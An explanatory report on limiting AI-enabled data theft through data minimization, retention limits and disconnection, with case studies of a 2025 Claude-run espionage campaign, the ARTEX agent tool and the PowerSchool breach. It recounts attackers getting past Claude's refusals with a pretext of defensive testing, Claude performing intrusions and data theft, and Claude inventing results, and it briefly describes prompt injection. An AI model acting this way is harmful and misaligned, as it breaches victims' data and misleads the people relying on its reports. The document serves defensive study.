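# Data minimization and deliberate disconnection as defenses against AI-enabled data theft

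## How data is stolen and what deletion or disconnection can change

Data theft is the copying of information out of an organization's computer systems without permission. Security specialists call the copying exfiltration. Most defenses, such as strong passwords, prompt software updates, and staff who watch for unusual network traffic, are meant to keep intruders out or catch them early. Data minimization and disconnection limit what an intruder can take, on the assumption that one will eventually get in. An organization can collect less information about people, delete records sooner, or keep records on paper or on computers that aren't connected to any network.

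Attackers use AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out many steps toward a goal, for work that used to need skilled people. Organizations also give AI assistants permission to read their mail, files and databases. If an assistant malfunctions or an outsider tricks it, it can leak anything it can read. In both cases, the size of the loss depends partly on what the organization decided much earlier about how much data to hold and where to hold it.

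### The stages of a theft

MITRE, an American non-profit research organization, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 15 goals. A typical theft of records involves about five of those goals.

An intruder first needs initial access, for instance through a stolen password or a flaw in an internet-facing program. The next step is discovery, in which the intruder works out which machines, accounts and databases exist. In lateral movement, the intruder goes from the first machine to others, often using passwords found on the way. Collection means gathering the data that looks valuable, and exfiltration means moving it out. According to MITRE, thieves often compress and encrypt the data before sending it, to avoid detection. They may send it over the same channel they use to control the compromised machines, and may limit the size of each transmission. The order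 varies, and an intruder who finds the customer database on the first machine doesn't need lateral movement.

ATT&CK also lists a goal called impact, which covers manipulating, interrupting or destroying systems and data. An attacker can do that without stealing anything. *Data Confidentiality* (Fisher, Craft and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes information security as resting on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Data is confidential as long as nobody has disclosed it without authorization. It has integrity if nobody has improperly changed or destroyed it. It is available if the people entitled to use it can do so when they need to.

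A criminal can attack the availability of a hospital's files by locking them, or their confidentiality by copying them. Extortion, which here means demanding payment to restore locked systems or not to publish stolen data, can use either method or both. A good backup restores availability, but Cyber Compliance Watch, summarizing a companion NIST guide, notes that organizations cannot undo a breach of confidentiality as they can repair damaged data. A backup can even make theft easier, since it is one more copy to steal. Deletion completely protects a record's confidentiality, but it also makes the record unavailable to anyone who later needs it.

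### What each measure does

The terms below overlap in everyday use, and vendors stretch some of them.

| Measure | Definition | Stage it acts on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data minimization | Collecting, sharing and keeping only the data a stated purpose needs | Collection: the intruder finds less |
| Retention limit | A date or event after which an organization must delete data or make it anonymous | Collection: older records are gone |
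| Air gap | The absence of any network connection between a computer or network and the outside | Initial access, lateral movement and exfiltration |
| Network separation | A policy of keeping work computers off the internet, with controlled ways to move files across | Initial access and exfiltration |
| Offline records | Records on paper or on storage with no network connection | Discovery and collection: a remote intruder cannot reach them |
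| Offline backup | A disconnected copy of data that an intruder cannot alter or delete | Impact: the organization can recover |

Data minimization includes retention limits, which restrict how long data is kept, and limits on what is collected or shared, such as not asking for a birth date or sending a supplier ten fields of a record instead of forty. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, requires both for personal data. A retention limit only affects the copies it covers. If the main database deletes a record after seven years but an old backup, a spreadsheet export and a supplier's copy all keep it, the record exists until the last copy is deleted.

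An air gap, as officially defined for US government use, still allows data to pass between systems. The Committee on National Security Systems' glossary requires that the two systems have no physical connection and that any data pass between them "only manually, under human control" (CNSS, 2015, which took the wording from an internet engineering document). Someone can therefore carry a USB drive across, and that drive can bring malicious software in or take stolen files out.

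IBM's *What is an air gap?* uses the term more broadly, to cover "logical" and cloud-based arrangements as well as physical ones. IBM rates physical air gaps as the most secure but also the most laborious to update and restore from, and describes the other kinds as more practical but less robust. A backup that is still connected by cable and isolated only by software would fail the US government's first condition.

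Network separation is weaker than an air gap by design. Office computers have no internet access but stay connected to one another, and files still cross through approved channels. An intruder who gets one malicious file through can move around inside the network, but getting a large volume of data out is harder.

Disconnection therefore depends on the barrier holding, and it does little against an employee who already has access behind it. Deletion does not depend on a barrier. It works whether or not anyone notices the intruder, and even against attack methods that nobody has invented yet, but the organization loses the data too.

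### A simple model of expected loss

A rough formula shows how much the length of storage matters:

expected records stolen per year = yearly chance of a breach × records added per year × years kept

The last two terms multiplied together give the size of the store, once the organization has been running for at least as long as it keeps its records. An organization that adds 100,000 records a year and keeps them for 20 years has 2 million records for an intruder to take. If it keeps them for 7 years, it has 700,000, a cut of 65%. The breach chances in the table are illustrations, not estimates for any real industry.

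| Years kept | Records in store | Expected loss per year at a 5% breach chance | Expected loss per year at a 10% breach chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 2,000,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| 7 | 700,000 | 35,000 | 70,000 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

Halving the retention period offsets a doubling of breach frequency, since 20 years at 5% and 10 years at 10% both give an expected loss of 100,000 records a year. Cutting retention from 20 years to 7 offsets almost a tripling of breach frequency. This is the main quantitative argument for deletion as an answer to AI-enabled attacks. An organization can only partly influence how often attackers succeed, but it has nearly full control over how long it keeps data, at least where no law or court requires retention.

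The same formula covers disconnection if "years kept" is changed to "years kept within reach of the network". An organization that holds 20 years of records but moves everything older than two years onto paper or disconnected drives exposes 200,000 records to a remote intruder. That is fewer than it would expose by deleting records at seven years, and it keeps the whole archive. However, staff then have to fetch old files by hand, and someone has to guard the room where they are stored.

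The model leaves out quite a lot, and the omissions mostly flatter deletion.

Cutting retention from 20 years to 7 removes 65% of the records, but records differ in how long they stay harmful. A payment card number is worthless a few years after the card expires, while a birth date never changes and a psychiatric diagnosis can damage someone decades later. If the harm a record can do falls by 10% for each year of its age, the shorter retention period reduces the potential harm by about 41%, because the deleted records were the less dangerous ones. For birth dates and diagnoses, the full 65% reduction applies. But the remaining 700,000 records are also most damaging to lose when they contain such facts, because the harm continues long after the theft and deleting the originals afterward does not reduce it.

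The same person can also appear in many records, so deleting old ones removes a smaller share of people than of records. A clinic might have 100,000 patients who each stay for ten years and generate one record a year, with 10,000 leaving and 10,000 joining annually. Cutting its retention from 20 years to 7 would remove 65% of the records but only 45% of the people, from 290,000 to 160,000. Halving retention from 20 years to 10 would still leave 190,000 people, so it would not offset a doubling of breaches here either. A thief would get less of long-standing patients' history, but their names and birth dates would stay in the store for as long as they are patients.

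The formula counts only the records held at the moment of a breach, but an intruder with lasting access also copies each new record as it arrives. When retention is long, this hardly matters, since six undetected months add 50,000 records to a store of 2 million. When retention is short, the new records can far outnumber the stored ones. An organization that deletes records after one month holds about 8,300 at any moment, yet an intruder who stays for a year can take more than 108,000. Very short retention limits therefore protect much less without quick detection.

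The formula treats the chance of a breach as fixed, so it may understate the benefit of keeping less data. If thieves choose targets by how much data they can steal, a smaller store could lower the chance of an attack as well as the loss from one. That is plausible for extortion gangs, but automated attacks that cost little per target would weaken the effect.

### What AI changes

AI most directly changes the first term in the formula. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. They wrote that AI is making sophisticated hacking cheaper and available to more attackers, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The letter is a forecast, and several of its signatories sell AI or security products, but the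 mechanism is plausible. When skilled labor is scarce, attackers use it on rich targets, and a small clinic or school is safe partly because it isn't worth the effort. An agent that does most of the work, as one did in an espionage campaign in 2025, removes some of that protection.

An attacker's speed matters mainly for defenses other than deletion. If discovery, collection and exfiltration together take an hour, a security team that takes a day to react to an alert will be too late to stop the theft. Deletion works regardless of the attacker's speed because the data was removed before the intrusion began.

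AI also makes stolen data easier to exploit. The data is often a disorganized mix of years of email, scanned letters, call notes and chat logs. Finding the valuable parts used to take keyword searches and tedious reading, so much of an archive was safe in practice because going through it wasn't worth the effort. A language model can read all of it and list everyone who mentions an illness, a debt or a password. This raises the harm per record, especially for old free text that an organization has kept because storing it was cheaper than sorting it. An intruder could also run the model before exfiltration and take only the useful pages, which would make the outgoing traffic smaller and harder to spot.

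An AI integration is a connection that lets an AI tool read or act on an organization's data. Access scope is the set of data that a person, program or tool can read. Indart points out in *How to update data privacy tools to cut cybersecurity risk* that software agents now handle sensitive information alongside people. Their legitimate access can become a leak within seconds through accidental disclosure or prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text that the AI reads and then follows as an instruction.

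A widely connected assistant can already find and reach data across an organization's systems, so an outsider who can steer it can skip the discovery and lateral movement stages of a theft and needs only a way to get the answer out. A single question can bring up a file that an employee had permission to open for ten years but never found. Deleting records or keeping them offline reduces what the assistant can read. Narrowing the assistant's access does the same without destroying anything, and amounts to data minimization within the organization.

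### Why encryption does not replace deletion

Instead of deleting or disconnecting data, an organization could keep everything and encrypt it, so that only someone with the right key, in effect a long secret number, can read it. A thief who copies the encrypted files without the key gains nothing for now. Indart argues for a version called attribute-based encryption, in which the rule about who may decrypt a file travels with the file, so a leaked medical record would stay unreadable to anyone without permission. Indart is a product executive at the technology company NTT Research and so not a neutral judge, but the idea does address the problem that most access controls stop working once a file leaves the organization's systems.

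Encryption protects data less well than deletion partly because organizations have to read their own data. An attacker who takes over an employee's account, or steers an AI assistant working on the employee's behalf, receives the data already decrypted. Organizations also lose control of their keys, and Indart cites a 2023 NIST analysis that found problems with key management and misconfigured policies even in attribute-based schemes.

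The other weakness of encryption is that a thief can store a stolen file until a key leaks or the encryption method fails. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The usual worry has been quantum computers, which could in theory break the methods that protect most internet connections, though none is powerful enough yet.

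AI has now added a second route. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced that each company had discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods used online, in tests of models it had not yet released. The methods' mathematics has been flawed from the start, so the weaknesses affect anything encrypted with them, whether last week or fifteen years ago.

The companies say that they see no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. They also say the weaknesses are unrelated to the papers Anthropic had published days earlier on lattice cryptography, which underlies some of those methods. In a statement that the NSA published on December 2, three US government offices also saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The companies are withholding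 their methods. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government had identified the affected standards or disclosed whether the discoveries weaken or break them. Two days before the joint statement, experts who spoke to Geller (2026) for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

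The statement therefore undermines the assumption that thieves will be unable to read encrypted files for as long as the contents matter, which could be eighty years for a child's birth date or a genetic condition. It does not show that they can read them today. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027. US agencies have until 2030 to switch key exchange on their most important systems and until 2035 to finish, according to Matishak and Martin. Switching protects data from then on, but not copies stolen earlier, because the owner cannot re-encrypt a file on somebody else's disk.

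A well-encrypted archive whose keys the thief never obtained is probably at much less risk than a recording of ordinary web traffic. Web connections depend on public-key methods such as RSA, which let two parties who have never met set up a secret key. Stored files mostly rely on symmetric ciphers, most commonly AES, in which one key both locks and unlocks the data. The companies and the government both recommend replacing public-key methods, which suggests that the undisclosed weaknesses are in those methods, though no one has confirmed this. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide written with the FBI and other agencies, describes AES with 256-bit keys as resistant to quantum attack. AI has made some progress against AES too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one, but the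 attack doesn't affect systems in use. The archive's advantage shrinks if the organization encrypted the AES key with a public-key method and the thief has that encrypted key as well.

Encrypted data can also be deleted by destroying its key, which the same NSA guide calls cryptographic erase and lists among its secure deletion methods for drives. This is fast, but the scrambled data left behind is unreadable only while the cipher remains secure. If a thief copied that data before the erasure and the cipher later fails, the thief can read the deleted records. Overwriting the drive would not have prevented this either, because the records needed to be deleted before the theft.

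## The 2025 espionage campaign run largely by an AI agent

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, detected a group using Claude to break into organizations' networks. The company spent the next ten days investigating the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and authorities. The main source on the campaign is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, reports roughly 30 targets, and confirms "a handful" of successful intrusions.

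The group connected Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run programs, to standard, freely available hacking tools. The group's own software mostly split each attack into small jobs and passed them to separate copies of Claude. A job such as checking whether a password works can look legitimate on its own, and no copy had information about the whole attack. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work (the individual steps of an intrusion).

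### The campaign phase by phase

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases, beginning with setup, which people did almost entirely themselves. They chose the targets, which included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They also got around Claude's training to refuse harmful requests by posing as employees of cybersecurity firms running defensive tests. Holding less data would probably not have taken an organization off the list. Spies are interested in a chemical manufacturer because of the processes it uses now, which it can't delete.

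Claude then surveyed several targets at once, listing their systems and looking for weak points. In one successful intrusion, it also mapped the internal network and identified databases and other valuable systems without human guidance. Disconnection would have helped, because a survey over the network cannot find an air-gapped machine. Network separation would have hidden office computers from the outside, though not a public website or customer portal. Switching off old systems also helps because it leaves fewer places to look for flaws, though deleting records makes no difference at this stage.

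In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a flaw, write a program to exploit it and test the program. A person then reviewed the results for two to ten minutes and approved the attack. Retention limits would not have prevented the break-in, because deleting records doesn't fix a flaw in software. An air gap would have protected any system behind it, but an organization can't air-gap a service that its customers use over the internet.

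Once inside, Claude collected passwords and digital certificates, some from configuration files, and tried them on other systems to learn what each one opened. People reviewed what it had collected and decided whether to use it on particularly sensitive systems. Limits on what each account can access matter most in this phase. If a stolen password belongs to an account that can read only one database, the intruder can't use it to read any others. Passwords are also stored data, and one that a programmer left in a configuration file can stay valid for years after everyone has forgotten it. Canceling passwords that seem unused leaves fewer for an intruder to find, but it may break a forgotten program that still needs one.

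Claude worked most independently when collecting data. In Anthropic's example, it logged in to a database with a stolen password, copied account details and scrambled passwords, and created an account through which the group could return. It then sorted the results and wrote a summary. This took two to six hours, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the findings and approving what to take. Deleting old accounts would have directly limited this theft, because a user table that lists everyone who left in the past ten years gives a thief more names and passwords than one that lists only current users. But Claude also searched a technology company's systems for proprietary information, which is valuable largely because the company still uses it. Retention limits therefore probably protect less against this kind of spying than against the theft of personal records.

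Throughout the campaign, Claude kept notes on what it had found and done, so an operator could resume an attack after a break or hand it to a colleague. Anthropic has evidence that the group passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying. Retention limits do little against intruders who stay that long, but narrow permissions and disconnection still restrict which new documents they can see.

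The operators therefore still decided whom to attack, when to proceed and how much data to take, but these decisions took very little time. In the two examples, humans accounted for about 1% to 14% of the working time. The AI worked for three to ten hours across both examples, not counting the search for passwords in between, so with prompt approvals the theft could be over within a day.

### Where invented results slowed the work

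Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything it claimed. Anthropic regards these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The AI's invented results probably hinder breaking in more than they hinder sorting stolen data. Trying a false password wastes time and can leave a failed login in the victim's records, where a defender might notice it. Opening a worthless document that the AI marked as valuable wastes only a minute of the thief's time. The campaign also used a 2025 model, so its error rate is a poor guide to how often newer models make mistakes.

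### Why sorting makes forgotten files worth stealing

Claude read large volumes of stolen material, identified proprietary information and graded it by intelligence value. Anthropic infers this partly because far more text went into the model than came out, as one would expect if it was reading files rather than writing explanations for its operators.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect on an old archive. Suppose a thief copies a million documents, of which 100 are worth $500 each and the rest nothing. A person paid $30 an hour reads one document a minute, and an AI model reads one for a tenth of a cent.

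| | Person | AI model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of reading one document | $0.50 | $0.001 |
| Cost of reading the archive | $500,000 | $1,000 |
| Value of the useful documents | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Share of useful documents needed to break even | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500,000 |

The thief loses $450,000 using human readers but makes $49,000 using the model. The model's errors hardly change this, because if it marks 1,000 documents as valuable and only 100 are, a person can check all 1,000 in about 17 hours for $500.

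If an organization deletes a random half of this archive, it halves both the value of the haul and the thief's reading costs, so sorting what remains is still profitable. The archive may still attract thieves, but half of the harmful documents no longer exist. Deleting selectively works better. The organization could have a model search its files for diagnoses, passwords and identity documents and remove any the organization doesn't need, although the model would need access to every file during the search.

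Claude runs on computers that Anthropic controls, so any stolen file it read had already left the victim's network, which makes the sorting somewhat easier to detect. A thief who wanted to sort the files first and send out only the best pages would need to run a model inside that network. The thief could do this with a model whose weights anyone can download, but a capable one needs powerful hardware.

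Criminals can also buy this kind of analysis. In October 2026, a Microsoft executive described a paid service that analyzes email inboxes and is tied to more than 10,000 organizations, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details AI-Enabled Cyberattacks on Cloud Systems and Email* (2026). The article links the service to fraud preparation, where years of old invoices and payment discussions would be useful.

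### The extortion case of August 2025

Three months before the espionage report, Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the victims' files rather than locking them, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude helped decide which data to take, and read the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand.

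Anthropic considers the espionage campaign an escalation because a person still directed the extortion operation and began its intrusions through compromised remote-access connections. But the extortion case is more relevant to data minimization. An extortionist's leverage comes from records that would embarrass or endanger people if published, and many organizations keep such records long after they need them. An extortionist can't threaten to publish the files of patients who left a clinic 15 years ago if the clinic has deleted them. An offline backup would not have helped the victims, since they still had their data.

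### ARTEX and the attacks of 2026

Attackers no longer had to build such a system themselves after July 2026, when a developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX, a free program that takes a goal in plain language and has several AI agents pursue it. The developer intended it for penetration testing, in which a tester tries to break into an organization's systems with its permission and reports the weaknesses. Attackers were using it by August, according to the FBI alert reproduced in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026). The developer withdrew ARTEX on October 8, after people had copied it more than 12,000 times, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026).

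ARTEX has no AI model of its own and connects to whichever one the user chooses. The FBI found that the copies attackers controlled most often used Chinese models, especially the cheap DeepSeek Flash models, which showed no noticeable safeguards when the user described the work as penetration testing. Anthropic could stop the 2025 campaign because the group's requests passed through Anthropic's own service, where it could see them and ban the accounts. A developer cannot do this when an attacker runs a downloaded model on private hardware.

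Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes the largest known campaign. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940, and that Canada links to China, used ARTEX to speed up an attack through ConnectWise, which supplies software to firms that manage other companies' computers. The group targeted hundreds of organizations, and in some cases it gained administrator-level access to an organization's cloud systems less than three hours after selecting it as a target. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026) repeats Microsoft's main findings.

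These figures count targets and access, not stolen data. The FBI reports attempted sign-ins to more than 2,250 customer accounts in the ConnectWise case but doesn't say how many succeeded. It does report that thieves took personal information on about 67,000 people in a set of financially motivated ARTEX attacks on South Korean financial institutions. That total doesn't separate current from former customers, so it doesn't show how much data a shorter retention period would have protected.

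The ConnectWise attack affected customers of a cloud backup service. Such a service needs ongoing access to the data it copies, so an intruder who compromises the supplier may be able to reach many of its customers. A backup on a disconnected drive needs no ongoing access, although someone has to connect the drive for each new copy.

ARTEX is also good at finding things that organizations have neglected. The FBI's examples include old services, supplier portals and applications that individual departments set up. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers using ARTEX to search GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for the secret keys that applications use to log in to an organization's cloud. AI agents then used those keys to act inside the organizations. Anyone could find an exposed key before, but a person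 had to search for it. Once a copy of the key exists, deleting it from the code isn't enough, so the organization has to cancel the key.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security looked at infrastructure around the world that was running AI-enabled hacking tools. It attributed about 46% of what it identified to ARTEX, 28% to CyberStrikeAI and 14% to PentAGI. It did not estimate how many attacks use ARTEX. Some of the infrastructure may belong to legitimate testers, and the count would not include well-hidden servers.

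In another notice on December 5, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), the FBI calls ARTEX one example of a broader shift toward largely automated attacks. The FBI uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order requires it, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). Stanton's *What is ARTEX?* (2026) reports no evidence that ARTEX caused the outages at Microsoft, American banks and other organizations around the time of the November alert.

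### How far the evidence goes

Outsiders can check little of Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign. The company names no victims and publishes no technical traces of the kind the FBI lists in its December notice, such as the network addresses that attackers used. It doesn't give its evidence for blaming a Chinese state-sponsored group or explain how it calculated the 80 to 90 percent figure. It also sees only what people do with Claude. Any work the group did by hand or with other software would be missing from its records, so the true human share may be larger.

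Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it sells AI models and recommends them for defense in the same report. But a company trying only to advertise its model would be unlikely to admit that attackers fooled the model with a simple cover story, that the model invented results, or that most of the targets were apparently never breached. The broad account is probably right, but the percentage is less certain.

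The ARTEX attacks make it more plausible that AI agents can do this kind of work, because Microsoft and agencies in three countries describe similar activity. But their evidence overlaps. Canada took the three-hour figure from Microsoft, and the FBI cites earlier reporting for the same figure, so several agencies may be repeating one observation.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* on November 24, 2026, after seeing what it called "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The October breach of the European Commission may have been one of them. The agency disputes that the attacks are new in kind. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes its view that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that good practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen.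 The attacks also produce a lot of unusual traffic, which makes them easy to detect for now.

Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) supports this view. It names six groups, some well known before ARTEX existed, that used the tool to speed up their existing methods. If this view is right, organizations need strong logins, prompt software updates and good monitoring, but AI gives them no special reason to start deleting their archives.

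The argument is sound about how intruders get in, but good practice has to hold everywhere, and the NCSC itself describes these tools as exhaustive in their searches. Suppose an organization has 200 systems, each with an independent 99% chance of being properly secured. A human team with time to examine ten of them has about a 10% chance of finding a gap, while an agent that examines all 200 has an 87% chance. Real gaps aren't independent, and many are no use to an intruder, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect. Still, AI could make breaches much more frequent in this way without any new techniques, and the same weaknesses would then do more harm than they used to.

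A week after its November post, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute has built. The test's builders had not planted a flaw for the models to find. If attackers get models that can reliably discover unknown flaws, installing updates promptly will protect less, because those flaws won't have fixes yet. Solving the test doesn't show that the models could breach a defended organization, though, and the FBI found attackers mostly using cheaper models. In December, the NCSC still advised exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing updates within hours.

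Standard security advice also includes some of the measures that limit what an intruder can take. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends eight steps to defend against AI agents, including limiting the access of users and applications, removing unneeded services, separating important systems, and keeping offline or otherwise protected backups. The FBI adds that programs should log in with short-lived credentials that allow only a specific task, and that systems should cut off suspicious accounts automatically because a person may be too slow. None of the Canadian steps concerns deleting old records, so an organization could follow all eight and still hold 20 years of personal data that an intruder could steal.

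## Old records in the PowerSchool and Latitude breaches

Criminals stole personal data from PowerSchool's North American school databases in December 2024 and from Latitude Financial, an Australian lender, in March 2023. Much of the data in both breaches was many years old. The victims or their regulators later published its age, so it is possible to estimate how much of it a retention limit would have protected. The total from the South Korean ARTEX attacks can't be used for such an estimate. Nobody has reported that the attackers in the PowerSchool or Latitude breaches used AI.

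### One support login, many databases

PowerSchool is an American company that sells a student information system, in which schools keep registration, attendance, emergency and medical details. Each customer has a separate database. In Canada, most customers are school boards, the public bodies that run an area's schools. PowerSchool's support staff can access a customer's database through a website called PowerSource if the customer has switched on remote maintenance.

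According to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Privacy Complaint Report* (2025), the intruder used the login of a subcontractor who did this support work. PowerSource didn't require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, from PowerSchool's own users because the company had not originally designed the site to support one. The intruder went from there into one board's database after another and ran a script that copied the student and educator tables from each. PowerSchool discovered the theft on December 28, 2024, when a ransom demand arrived. The company says it encrypted stored data, but this didn't stop the intruder, who had a valid login.

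The theft affected about 5.2 million Canadians, including 3.86 million in Ontario. In Alberta, it affected over 700,000 people at 33 school authorities, according to the provincial privacy regulator's *Investigation into the PowerSchool Breach* (OIPC Alberta, 2025).

The PowerSchool breach was close to a controlled experiment on data retention. The same intruder ran the same script against the same software, so the boards' losses differed mainly because of what each had stored.

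### How far back the records went

Ontario's investigation covered 20 school boards and the provincial education ministry, which runs some special schools. The investigator listed the earliest records each of them lost.

| Institution | Oldest student records | Oldest educator records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peel | 1965 | 2023 |
| Simcoe Muskoka Catholic | 1984 (secondary), 2003 (elementary) | 1984 (secondary), 2003 (elementary) |
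| Toronto | 1985 | 2006 |
| London Catholic | 1993 (adult education), 2008 (other students) | 2013 |
| Wellington Catholic | 1996 | 2013 |
| Durham | 1997 | 2013 |
| Ottawa Catholic | 1998 | 1998 |
| Ministry of Education | 1999 | 1999 |
| Dufferin-Peel Catholic | 2003 | 2022 |
| York Region | 2005 | 2022 |
| Brant Haldimand Norfolk Catholic | 2009 | 2012 |
| Nine other boards | 2015 | 2015 to 2022 |
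| Northeastern Catholic | 2020 | 2020 |

Eight of the 21 institutions lost student records from before 2000, while ten lost none from before 2015. Someone who left school in 2010 had no student records stolen from those ten boards.

A deletion policy probably didn't protect these boards. Nine share the same starting year, and several give September 2015 exactly, which looks more like the month they began using the software than the result of regular purging. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario found that few institutions had a retention schedule in their PowerSchool contracts. The report describes only one institution moving to an annual purge, and that was after the breach. The nine boards' older files may well survive on paper or in another system. If so, their experience supports keeping old records out of a connected database, whether or not anyone deletes them.

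Peel, a large school board next to Toronto, had student records going back to 1965 but educator records going back only to 2023. It lost data on 943,082 students and 18,760 staff, a spokesperson told Global News (2025). The totals aren't directly comparable, because schools always have far fewer staff than students. But the dates suggest that a board can run this software without keeping decades of old staff records in it.

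The starting dates are a poor guide to how much data each board lost. Peel's records go back 20 years further than Toronto's, yet Peel lost data on about half a million fewer students. One record of an adult learner from 1965 would give a board the same starting date as a complete archive going back to that year. Nine of the ten boards with the shortest histories are in northern Ontario, where boards tend to be small, so any difference in totals between boards with short and long histories would be partly due to size.

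A fair test would compare boards by the number of people exposed per current student. The Ontario report gives no counts for individual boards, and some of the counts published elsewhere are doubtful. Global News confirmed Toronto's student total with the board but could not confirm the worldwide figures it came from. A TechSpot table lists 39,693 teachers for Peel, about twice the board's own staff count. The same table's figures for Calgary add up to 727,000 people, which would leave almost nobody for Alberta's other 32 school authorities if the provincial total is only a little over 700,000.

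### Toronto's 1.25 million former students

Toronto's school board confirmed that the breach affected 1.49 million students, and it serves about 240,000 a year, according to *Toronto school district says 40 years of student data stolen*. Roughly 84% of the affected students had therefore already left.

If 1.25 million students left over the 39 school years from 1985 to 2024, about 32,000 left each year on average. This gives a rough way to estimate how many records different retention limits would have removed.

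| How long the board keeps a record after the student leaves | Students in the database | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indefinitely (what happened) | 1,490,000 | none |
| 10 years | 560,000 | 62% |
| 7 years | 464,000 | 69% |
| 1 year | 272,000 | 82% |
| Not at all | 240,000 | 84% |

Even a generous ten-year limit would have achieved about three quarters of the largest possible reduction. Having a limit matters much more than whether it is seven years or ten. The calculation assumes steady enrollment. If Toronto had more students in earlier decades, the limits would have removed a larger share of the records.

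According to the Toronto District School Board's *PowerSchool Cyber Incident* (2025), the board kept the records to answer requests for transcripts, but the system didn't contain marks or report cards. The database presumably served as an index for finding the real file. An index needs a name, a birth date, a student number and perhaps a school, but not the home phone numbers, health card numbers or notes of whether a student is Indigenous that the intruder may have taken for students going back to 1985. The board could also have kept the index on a computer with no network connection, though replies would have been slower.

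Former students lost less information per person. The board lists ten kinds of information for students who left before September 2017 and 16 for later students. The six extra kinds include medical conditions, residency status and principals' notes on discipline. On the assumptions above, about a million of the 1.49 million victims belong to the older group. Deleting all their records would have cut the number of victims by more than two thirds but kept the most sensitive material in the system.

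### Numbers that schools should not have collected

Some of the stolen data should never have been in the system, regardless of its age. The investigator asked certain Ontario institutions why they held students' health card numbers, insurance policy numbers and social insurance numbers, which Canadians use for tax and employment. Most admitted they had no authority to collect these numbers. Five said office staff had entered social insurance numbers without authorization.

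Toronto's school board had collected health card numbers in case a child needed urgent care during the school day. That purpose ends when the child leaves school, but the board still had numbers for people who had started school in the 1980s. It has since deleted all the numbers and stopped asking for them, which suggests it could manage without them.

In Newfoundland and Labrador, the intruder took provincial health-plan numbers from the records of 244,917 current and former students. The province's privacy commissioner concluded that the education department had no authority to collect or keep the numbers, according to OIPC Newfoundland and Labrador's *Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner releases Report P-2026-001* (2026). Student records there went back to 1995. Not collecting the numbers would have protected all of these students, including the current ones, whom a retention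 limit would not have helped.

A rule against collecting certain data is weak if the software still has a field for it, as the five Ontario institutions found. After the breach, Ontario institutions removed the fields.

Keeping information elsewhere also protected it. Toronto did not store attendance, individual education plans or social insurance numbers in the PowerSchool system, and its psychologists and speech therapists kept medical information separately, so the intruder got none of this data.

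### Why a board's own server didn't help

PowerSchool's customers can run their database on their own premises or have the company host it. Two of the Ontario institutions and four in Alberta ran their own servers, and the intruder reached databases of both kinds. Keeping a server on site does not make it more isolated than a hosted one if the same support login gives access to both.

The remote maintenance setting mattered much more. It was off by default, but a board could switch it on for chosen dates or leave it "always on", as many did. PowerSchool told the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario that institutions without the "always on" setting weren't affected, but according to the report, the intruder also got into databases where a board had allowed maintenance for a period that overlapped with the attack. The investigation covered only institutions that reported a breach,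 so it did not test PowerSchool's claim on the others.

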